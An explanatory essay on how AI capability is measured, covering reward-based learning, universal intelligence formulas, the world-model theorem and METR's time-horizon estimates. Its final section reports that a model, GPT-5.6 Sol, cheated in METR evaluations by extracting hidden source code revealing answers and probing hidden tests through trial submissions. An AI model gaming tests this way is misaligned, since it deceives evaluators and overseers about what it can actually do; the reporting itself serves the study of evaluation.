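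*ARC-AGI-3* never tells players the goal of a game, but it does guide them by starting with a tutorial level and then requiring them to combine what they learned in earlier levels. Human players get the same help, so it does not make comparisons between them and AI agents unfair. But the help makes success weaker evidence that an agent could also succeed in environments that nobody designed for learning.

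Curious agents may also learn skills specific to their training environment. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue that curiosity keeps an agent focused on its current environment and can lead it to overfit to the details. In Burda and colleagues' tests, practice on the first level of Super Mario Bros. helped a great deal on the second, which had the same daytime colours. It helped less on the third, a night-time level, and did not help there at all with one of the two methods of compressing the screen. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) still describes learning methods as highly effective when rewards are frequent, and finds that each kind of self-generated reward fails in its own characteristic ways.

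### "Reward is enough"

If a detailed reward can solve much of a problem for an agent, a very simple reward should leave that part to the agent. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and mislead other animals that might steal them. These tasks require perception, memory and social skill, but the squirrel doesn't need a separate reward for each.

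"Reward Is Enough" uses AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, as its main example. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero became good at all of them and discovered new openings, although its reward contained no information about any of these skills.

Silver and colleagues claim that many abilities will arise from a reward that was not chosen to teach them. This goes further than saying that a designer can, in principle, produce any behaviour by choosing a reward for that purpose, which they concede. For example, an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology and build a company to collect as many as possible. In an environment as rich as the natural world, they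 argue, almost any reward would require intelligence.

Herbert Roitblat replied in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that Silver and colleagues' argument is circular because they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that achievement by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. The objection would be decisive if they claimed only that some reward can be found to fit any behaviour. But their stronger claim is not circular, because it could turn out to be false. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might do so for years without learning to persuade anyone.

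Roitblat's point about AlphaZero is more damaging. Its designers gave it the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them. It did not have to work out that it was playing a game or that players take turns. They also had it play against itself, which helped with the reward because whenever one side lost the other won, so even its games as a beginner contained wins to learn from. AlphaZero is good evidence that a simple reward can be enough for a program to develop many skills within a game that people have already set up for it.

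The pebble example has the same limitation if we use it to defend benchmarks. The agent needs many abilities only because its world is so complicated. According to McGill University course slides on the hypothesis, also called *Reward is Enough*, the natural world is rich enough, but most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not.

Silver and colleagues also accept that an agent cannot learn from a very long or endless stream of experience without intermediate feedback, and they do not guarantee how quickly it would learn. The pebble collector gets feedback with every pebble. If it were rewarded only for founding a successful pebble company, it would have to act for a very long time before receiving its only reward.

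### What a single number leaves out

Some critics question whether a reward can express everything we might want an agent to do. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues object to the assumption that a reward must be a single number. Silver and colleagues treat methods with several objectives as special cases and prefer a general method that maximises one total reward.

A weighted total can rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose a cleaning robot can follow one of three policies. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third, which its owner prefers, scores 4 and 4. If cleanliness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the third policy always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot do what its owner wants. The owner could instead reward the lower of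 the two scores for each full day's work. That reward is still a single number, but it arrives only at the end of the day, so the robot gets less feedback as it works.

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible runs. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. They also provided efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task or report that none exists.

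*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes one of their counterexamples, in which the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in two situations. Imagine a robot that patrols two doors in turn and can see only the one in front of it. Its owner wants exactly one door open and doesn't care which. With a separate reward at each door:

(left open + right shut) + (left shut + right open) = (both open) + (both shut)

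The two policies the owner wants earn the same total reward as the two the owner doesn't want, so they cannot both earn more than both of the others. If the robot could remember what it did at the last door, the problem would disappear, because the reward could then depend on both doors. Abel and colleagues later showed that redefining the state can resolve the counterexample. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other difficult cases, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that require caution about risk.

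These results do not refute Silver and colleagues, who distinguish their hypothesis from the older idea that rewards can represent all goals. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and the paper with the counterexamples. The narrower lesson for benchmarks is that a test can leave out part of what people want because that part is hard to turn into points, and a perfect score is no evidence about that part.

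### Answers that a computer can check

Developers often train current reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering, with rewards almost as simple as AlphaZero's. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks the answer. Correct attempts earn a reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

*ARC-AGI-3* claims that these models make automation possible in any domain that provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct, as long as the underlying model already knows enough about the domain. According to the paper, the models' reasoning is therefore tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not.

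Prior knowledge matters because it can start an agent closer to the reward. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random needs 39 steps on average if it starts one step from the prize (400 − 19²), compared with 400 if it starts at the wall. Training a model on a huge body of text has a similar effect, because the model then often gets an answer right before anyone has rewarded it for doing so.

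If a model never solves a problem, it can't learn to solve it from a reward for correct answers alone. Suppose a training method compares five attempts at the same problem and updates the model based on the differences in reward. If the model succeeds 20% of the time, all five attempts fail in about a third of cases (0.8⁵). If it succeeds 1% of the time, all five fail in about 95% of cases (0.99⁵). When all five fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them unless the designer adds another reward.

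*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which look up information to answer questions. The main reward is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer matches the correct one. The agent also gets up to 0.25 for finding relevant information, even if its answer is wrong. The agent can therefore learn from a group of attempts whose answers were all equally bad.

The limit of 0.25 on the retrieval bonus ensures that a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one, but the bonus can still reverse the order of answers whose scores differ by less than 0.25. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 with no bonus would rank below one that scores 0.3 with the full bonus, for a total of 0.55. Potential-based shaping would leave the best policy unchanged, whereas a cap only limits how far the bonus can distort the ranking.

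### What people do before training begins

People provide more than the reward. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that current models succeed because people solve most of the problem beforehand. He lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the design of the network, the choice of problems and the measures of progress. The only machine contribution he lists is adjusting the network's parameters.

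His argument rests on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a definite test for a solution and known sets of possible states and moves. Protecting Venice from climate change is ill-structured because someone first has to decide whether to raise the city, build flood barriers or reduce carbon in the atmosphere, and even afterwards it may be unclear whether the decision was right. When people apply AI to an ill-structured problem, Roitblat says, they usually turn it into a well-structured one first. A test that starts from the well-structured version leaves out much of the work of solving the original problem.

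He also discusses a puzzle that shows the limits of rewarding progress. If we remove two opposite corners from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? They cannot, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Yet a board with 30 dominoes on it looks closer to a solution than one with 20, so a reward for each domino placed would only encourage the solver to keep searching for a solution that does not exist.

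Roitblat is right that a correct answer doesn't show how a system found it. His two lists are less convincing as a measure of how much people and the system each contributed. Parameter adjustment is a single item, but it produces nearly everything that distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. For example, people did not program AlphaZero's new openings. A student also relies on teachers, textbooks and other people's exam questions, but we still give the student some credit for the answers.

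He also predicted that current models could not solve problems that need insight unless someone had already published the answer. *ARC-AGI-3* reports at least one case that counts against a broad version of this prediction. In late 2025, the physicist Steve Hsu published an example of a reasoning-model system discovering a new result in quantum physics. The Foundation expects more such discoveries, but mainly where companies find it worth paying for the necessary data and automatic checks.

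### Beyond checkable problems

A model trained on checkable problems might also improve at work that no program can grade. If so, the help it received in training would matter less, because its ability would extend beyond the problems people had prepared.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training data than earlier models could. But the Foundation suspects that some of their success on its older visual puzzles came from practice. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not named the puzzles or explained which number stood for which colour. This strongly suggests that the model had seen such puzzles in training, but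 it doesn't show how much the practice raised its score.

The Foundation's April 2026 paper also reported that leading systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but in September the Foundation reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup. After such a large improvement, it is hard to argue that reasoning models cannot cope with unfamiliar games. But the improvement doesn't show that they have become better at work without an answer key, because a program can tell exactly when a player has won a game, and developers can use the public games to build practice material.

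A more direct test would compare the same model before and after training on checkable problems. Both versions would do work that has no answer key, such as choosing a research question, and experts would judge the results without knowing which version produced them. The experts might be inconsistent, but their judgments could not have been the reward during training.

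## Does averaging over many environments remove the help?

People choose the environments and rewards in an ordinary benchmark, so they can give the agent more help than they realise. One remedy is to test the agent in every possible environment. This would include environments that help the agent, hinder it or contain misleading hints, and nobody could have picked them to suit a particular agent.

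### The formula

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, proposed a measure of this kind, which they later called universal intelligence. It turns their informal definition, success at goals across a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π. E is the set of all *computable* environments, those where a program could calculate the probability of each next observation and reward. An environment that tosses coins qualifies, because a program can calculate the odds even though the tosses are unpredictable.

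V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1, since otherwise any agent that kept collecting small rewards forever would have an infinite score. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives the example of a robot with three buttons. On each turn, a ball appears at random in one of three cells. Pressing the matching button earns a reward of 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, and so on. A robot that watches the ball and always presses the matching button gets a total of 1, while one that always presses the first button has an expected total of 1/3.

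K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a thousand alternating ones and zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a program for a string with no pattern has to spell it out. The programs run on a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine that Legg and Hutter pick once and then keep. (A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language.)

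The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. A 3-bit program gives a weight of 1/8, and a 10-bit program gives about 1/1,000. On the machines that Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

The weights must be unequal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Someone who answered 58 would lose the point, so the test already rewards a preference for simplicity.

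Legg and Hutter argue that the measure ranks agents sensibly. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. In almost every environment with any structure, an agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would beat one that acts at random. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run, would score highest. It considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

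### Three environments

Suppose there were only three environments. We can compare an agent that always takes the same action with one that learns from its rewards:

| Environment | K | Weight | Fixed agent | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 0.9 whatever the agent does | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pays 1 for one particular action | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pays 1 for following a pattern | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |
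| Weighted total | | | 0.35 | 0.3625 |

The fixed agent happens to take the rewarded action in the second environment. The learner loses some reward there while it learns which action is rewarded.

Both agents get 0.225 (0.9 × 1/4) from the first environment without doing anything to earn it, and that is more than 60% of either total. The fixed agent gets its other 0.125 by luck. Only the learner can pick up a pattern, but it finishes just 0.0125 ahead. If the shortest program for the pattern had 7 bits instead of 5, the fixed agent would win, 0.35 to about 0.344.

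The full measure ranks agents better than this small example suggests. Every agent gets the 0.225, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The full measure also includes an environment that rewards a different action. If its program is also 3 bits long, the fixed agent gets nothing there and the learner gets another 0.1125, so the learner leads by 0.475 to 0.35. Averaging removes luck, because an action that is lucky in one environment is unlucky in another. But a reward that every agent receives stays in the average, so an agent with no intelligence can still have a respectable-looking score.

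### Balanced environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that environments with constant rewards waste testing time, because all agents do equally well in them. Such environments would also be among the most heavily weighted on many reference machines.

They therefore allow only *reward-sensitive* environments, in which the agent can always still affect its total reward. It may fall into a hole it can never leave, as long as its actions there still affect that total. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position in which every move loses. Designers could fix that by giving more points for losing later.

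The environments must also be *balanced*, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random gets zero on average. This rules out the environment that gives a reward of 0.9 whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also drop the limit on total reward and use the average reward per turn, because under a limit most of the reward tends to come early, which favours hasty agents.

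Balance sets a random agent's score to zero, but other null agents can still do well. In another of their examples, a robot again has three buttons, one for each of three cells. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell gives a reward of 1, the button for the black ball's cell gives −1, and the button for the empty cell gives 0. The balls appear in one of four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never in the first cell.

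A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2 per turn, while one that always presses the second or the third averages −1/4. A robot that presses at random therefore averages zero, so the environment is balanced. Yet the robot that always presses the first button scores half as much as one that always finds the white ball, without ever looking at the balls. Testers could cancel its luck only by adding environments in which a different button has the highest average.

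### Punishments as well as rewards

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, cancel luck more thoroughly. They pair every environment with a mirror image that works in exactly the same way except that every reward r becomes −r. If we add mirrors with the same weights to the three environments, the results are:

| Mirror environment | Weight | Fixed agent | Learner |
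|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.9 whatever the agent does | 1/4 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Costs 1 for one particular action | 1/8 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Costs 1 for following a pattern | 1/32 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Weighted total, mirrors only | | −0.35 | −0.24375 |
| Weighted total, originals and mirrors | | 0 | 0.11875 |

The fixed agent loses exactly as much in the mirrored environments as it gained in the originals. The learner keeps 0.11875 because, after a few punishments, it stops doing whatever reduces its reward.

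The proof that this works in general is short. For any agent π, imagine a second agent, π̄, that behaves as π would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Whatever π gains in an environment, π̄ loses in the mirror. If each environment has the same complexity as its mirror, then:

Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π)

An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way whether or not someone has flipped them, so π̄ and π are the same agent. Its score then equals minus itself, so the score must be zero.

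On an ordinary reference machine, an environment and its mirror may have different complexities, in which case the gains and losses would not cancel. Alexander and Hutter solve this by starting every program with a keyword, POS or NEG, that indicates whether to flip the rewards. In the three-environment example, the keyword would add one bit to every program, halving all the weights and leaving the comparison unchanged.

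On a machine of this type, any agent that ignores rewards scores zero, including agents that do nothing, act at random or repeat one action. Even an excellent chess program built to win would score zero, because its gains in chess would be cancelled by equal losses in mirror chess, where winning is punished. The symmetric measure therefore tests how well an agent uses rewards to guide its actions. Legg and Hutter would probably accept this, since they wanted agents that could take on any goal.

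The symmetric measure also gives negative intelligence scores to agents that reliably end up with punishments. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting every question right. They consider the score and its absolute value equally valid. The score measures performance, and the absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push its rewards up or down.

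### The weight of simple environments

The second environment and its mirror contribute (0.9 − 0.1) × 1/8 = 0.1 of the learner's remaining 0.11875, and the pattern contributes less than 0.02. About 84% of the score therefore comes from finding out which action gives more reward.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe see the same problem in the full measure. They estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was careless with simple things would score badly. They propose giving complex environments more weight and adjusting the difficulty to the agent during the test.

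Weighting by simplicity also leaves out most of social life. Alexander explains in *Extended subdomains* that an environment with intelligent beings in it needs a very long program, so it gets very little weight. He suggests letting the environment run a copy of the agent under test. For example, the agent could play rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself that has trained twice as much. That program takes only 10 or 20 lines, however sophisticated the opponent. But weak agents would then face weak opponents, so it would be hard to compare their scores with those of strong agents.

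### No free lunch

According to Alexander, the *no-free-lunch theorems* imply that all agents would have the same score if every environment had the same weight. A game with two turns shows why. On each turn, either the left or the right button gives a reward of 1, so there are four possible environments. One agent always presses left. The other presses left first and switches to right only if left gave no reward.

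| Buttons that pay | Always left | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 2 | 2 |
| Left, then right | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then left | 1 | 0 |
| Right, then right | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The learner does better than the fixed agent when the right button is rewarded on both turns, and worse when the rewarded button changes from right to left. If all four environments count equally, learning from the first turn gives it no advantage on average. If the two environments in which the same button is rewarded on both turns are weighted 3/8 each, and the other two 1/8 each, the learner averages 1.25 and the fixed agent still averages 1.

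Any measure that ranks one agent above another must therefore favour some environments, and agents whose assumptions suit those environments will do well. Legg and Hutter defend a preference for simplicity as part of intelligent behaviour rather than an arbitrary choice. This is reasonable because people could hardly learn anything in a world without regularities.

But the environments an agent meets will not necessarily be simple. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents would do better on Earth than AIXI because they start with knowledge about it. Google's self-driving software, for example, would drive better than AIXI, although it would do worse at anything else.

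### The choice of reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a program depends on the language. For any two machines, an environment's complexity can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. That difference hardly matters for a program of a million bits, but a difference of only 10 bits changes the weight of an environment by a factor of about 1,000.

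Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort an agent's score. They describe an environment in which the first action decides everything: one action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and another leads to "hell", with no reward ever. They then choose the reference machine so that this environment has 99.9% of the weight. An agent that goes to heaven scores above 0.999, and an agent that goes to hell scores below 0.001, whatever else either of them can do. If we can predict an agent's first action, whether the agent is AIXI or any other, we can choose a machine on which that action leads to hell.

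They also prove that any computable agent can score almost the maximum on some machine. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no reward once the agent deviates from it. If this environment has enough weight, following the policy is the best course, even if the policy is to do nothing. The machines are not very exotic by one standard, which is how many extra bits other programs need to run on them. They need only about 10 if the policy only has to be the best choice while it offers more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

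Experience would correct a similar mistake in a system that only makes predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, but that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it predicted, but an agent that expects hell if it tries something new never tries it and so never finds out that it was wrong.

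Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, and most defenders of the measure would exclude them. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One attempt looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that translate easily to and from a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard.

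Alexander and Hutter offer their symmetry condition as a partial answer. It excludes machines on which doing nothing scores highly, because an agent that does nothing ignores rewards and must score zero. But it still allows some strange machines, including one they describe on which a single contrived environment and its mirror dominate the score.

Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple, but they have not proved this. Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could even be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, we could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. But this concedes a good deal to the critics, because whoever chooses the machine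 then decides which tasks count, much as the designer of a benchmark does.

### An approximation that computers can run

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a measure that counts running time as well as length, such as Levin's, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

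*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) avoids calculating K by using random programs. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). Any given short program therefore turns up more often than any given longer one, so the plain average of an agent's rewards over many random programs approximates the weighted sum.

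They wrote the programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth for random numbers. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computation steps on a turn. They also discarded programs that had no instruction for reading the agent's actions or none for producing output, which removed many environments in which nothing the agent did could matter. The first bit of each program determined whether to flip the rewards, and they ran each program both ways. Alexander and Hutter later used the same method in their proof.

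Most agents took the test on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns in each environment, they finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected, from lowest to highest:

- an agent that acts at random, which scored zero;
- an agent that tracks the average reward for each action but ignores its observations;
- three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much each action is worth in each situation;
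- MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI.

In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, while the order of the other agents stayed the same. Giving MC-AIXI more planning effort consistently raised its score. Small changes to the machine, such as changing the number of symbols on its tape, made no important difference.

The simplest environments also mattered less than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate suggests. Programs of up to ten symbols made up almost 40% of the sample, and many programs had more than 20 symbols. Even ten symbols of BF amount to about 30 bits, far more than the 4 bits in the estimate.

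Legg and Veness are encouraged that BF was the first machine they tried, but acknowledge that it is only one machine. The agents ranked in the expected order, but this is also limited evidence that the test measures intelligence, because every agent except the random one was a program for learning from rewards, and no people took part.

People have taken a related test, which used small environments with random structure instead of random programs. Legg and Veness report that people did no better on it than a simple version of Q-learning. They suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people, and they consider the test too different from universal intelligence to count against it. Still, the result suggests that a score averaged over artificial environments can miss most of the abilities that people have and simple learning programs lack.

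### Goals from outside

Even when the environments are random programs, they supply the agent's goal through rewards. Legg and Hutter concede that the most accurate framework would separate the agent, the environment, and a goal system that interprets what happens and rewards the agent. People have a built-in goal system, which makes touching something hot painful, for example. Legg and Hutter included the goal system in the environment for convenience. They did not want to give the agent full control of it, because a perfect agent could then always award itself the maximum reward.

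Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that a test based on rewards does not separate solving a task from learning what the task is. In the second of the three environments, the learner scores 0.9 instead of 1 only because it has to find out which action gives the reward. It would have scored 1 if someone had told it.

They defend external goals mainly by arguing that intelligence has no observable consequences unless the agent has some objective. Sampling random programs also addresses part of the complaint about designers, because nobody has chosen the rewards to lead an agent to a solution. But the objective an agent needs could be its own, which the measure does not count. On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignored its rewards and pursued a difficult goal of its own would score exactly zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

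## What can success across many tasks prove?

Universal intelligence ranks agents by how well they do, but a high score does not show what an agent has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions. The proof is a strong argument for treating task success as evidence, because it applies to agents of any design, however they were trained.

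### Goals with several steps

Richens and colleagues use "environment" to mean a place and its rules, which does not include a reward. The agent receives its goal separately, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

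The proof assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the odds of each outcome never change;
- the agent can see the complete state of the environment and does not choose its actions at random;
- for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

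For example, if a perfect agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

A *world model* here is a set of estimates of P, the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate an estimate, P̂, from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

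|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose an action works half the time and δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.024 if it can handle goals of depth 1,001. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one, the error at depth 1,001 is at most about 0.07. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge of its environment to have even modest success at very long goals.

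An agent that succeeds at many tasks may still have learned nothing about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error in the estimated probability is about 0.0015 at depth 1,001 (with δ at 0.1), which is larger than the probability itself.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

In the proof, the agent must choose between two bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. A tester tells the robot to turn left or right, then push the door 100 times. If the robot turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times.

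A perfect agent chooses whichever is more likely. When r is 50, it turns right, because the door will almost certainly open more than 50 times. When r is 90, it turns left. If the tester raises r one step at a time, the robot switches from right to left at 70, so the tester can estimate that the door opens 70% of the time without looking inside the robot or watching the door. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the error depends on δ. The tester can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

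The method fails if every goal ends with the next action, because an agent then only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at such goals. Each task in a question set ends after one answer, so the theorem does not support conclusions from a high score on the set.

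They also tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. But the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The assumption may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

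*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2. It also shows that a much smaller collection of goals is enough, so a less general agent can still contain a world model.

### One environment, with the goals supplied

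The theorem lets us infer knowledge from completed tasks, but not general ability, because all the goals belong to a single environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. In a workshop where a warning light comes on whenever a motor overheats, for example, an agent can plan well without knowing whether the heat causes the light or the light causes the heat. It needs to know which is true when it moves to a workshop where someone has disconnected the light.

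The agent also receives its goals from someone else, so it never has to work out what the goal is, as players of ARC-AGI-3 do, or decide which goals are worth pursuing.

The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its knowledge. The proof requires success at only a small set of goals, and an agent could store the right moves for exactly those goals in a table. An observer could recover the world model from the table, but the agent would not know how to pursue any other goal. Richens and colleagues accept that their result proves only that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

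### Which work can a system do?

The practical case for task scores does not depend on the theorem. A company may want to know whether a system can maintain its software, and a regulator whether it can break into other people's computers. If the system can do these tasks, the consequences are much the same whether it relies on general intelligence or on extensive practice with similar tasks. As we saw, even Chollet accepts task scores for this purpose.

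The strength of this argument depends on how closely the test matches the work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote that it was still unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. They proposed expressing the scores in terms of human labour. Their measure, the *time horizon*, is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

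According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation estimates it as follows:

1. It assembles tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times.
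3. The model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The human times are less reliable than they may seem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used a value from an expert instead.

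The curve has the form:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 1/2, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with α = 7 and β = 1 would have a horizon of 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 49 minutes.

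A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. METR's professionals came to each task with little background, so their two hours of work is closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's.

The time a task takes people also explains only part of how hard it is for a model. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer could therefore find that it works always, sometimes or never, depending on which of these tasks their work resembles.

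### The latest horizons

GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

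Models have also begun to exceed what the test can reliably measure. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new results fell within the earlier margins of error. But when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For a buyer,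 these results are a reason to trust the horizon for work that a program can check and to ask for other evidence about everything else.

### Runs that break the rules

A time horizon also depends on which runs count as successes. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put code into its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

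METR calculated the horizon with three different rules:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. By the standard rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

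Each rule has a drawback. The standard rule may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. If cheating counts as success, the horizon partly measures how easy the scorer is to fool. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

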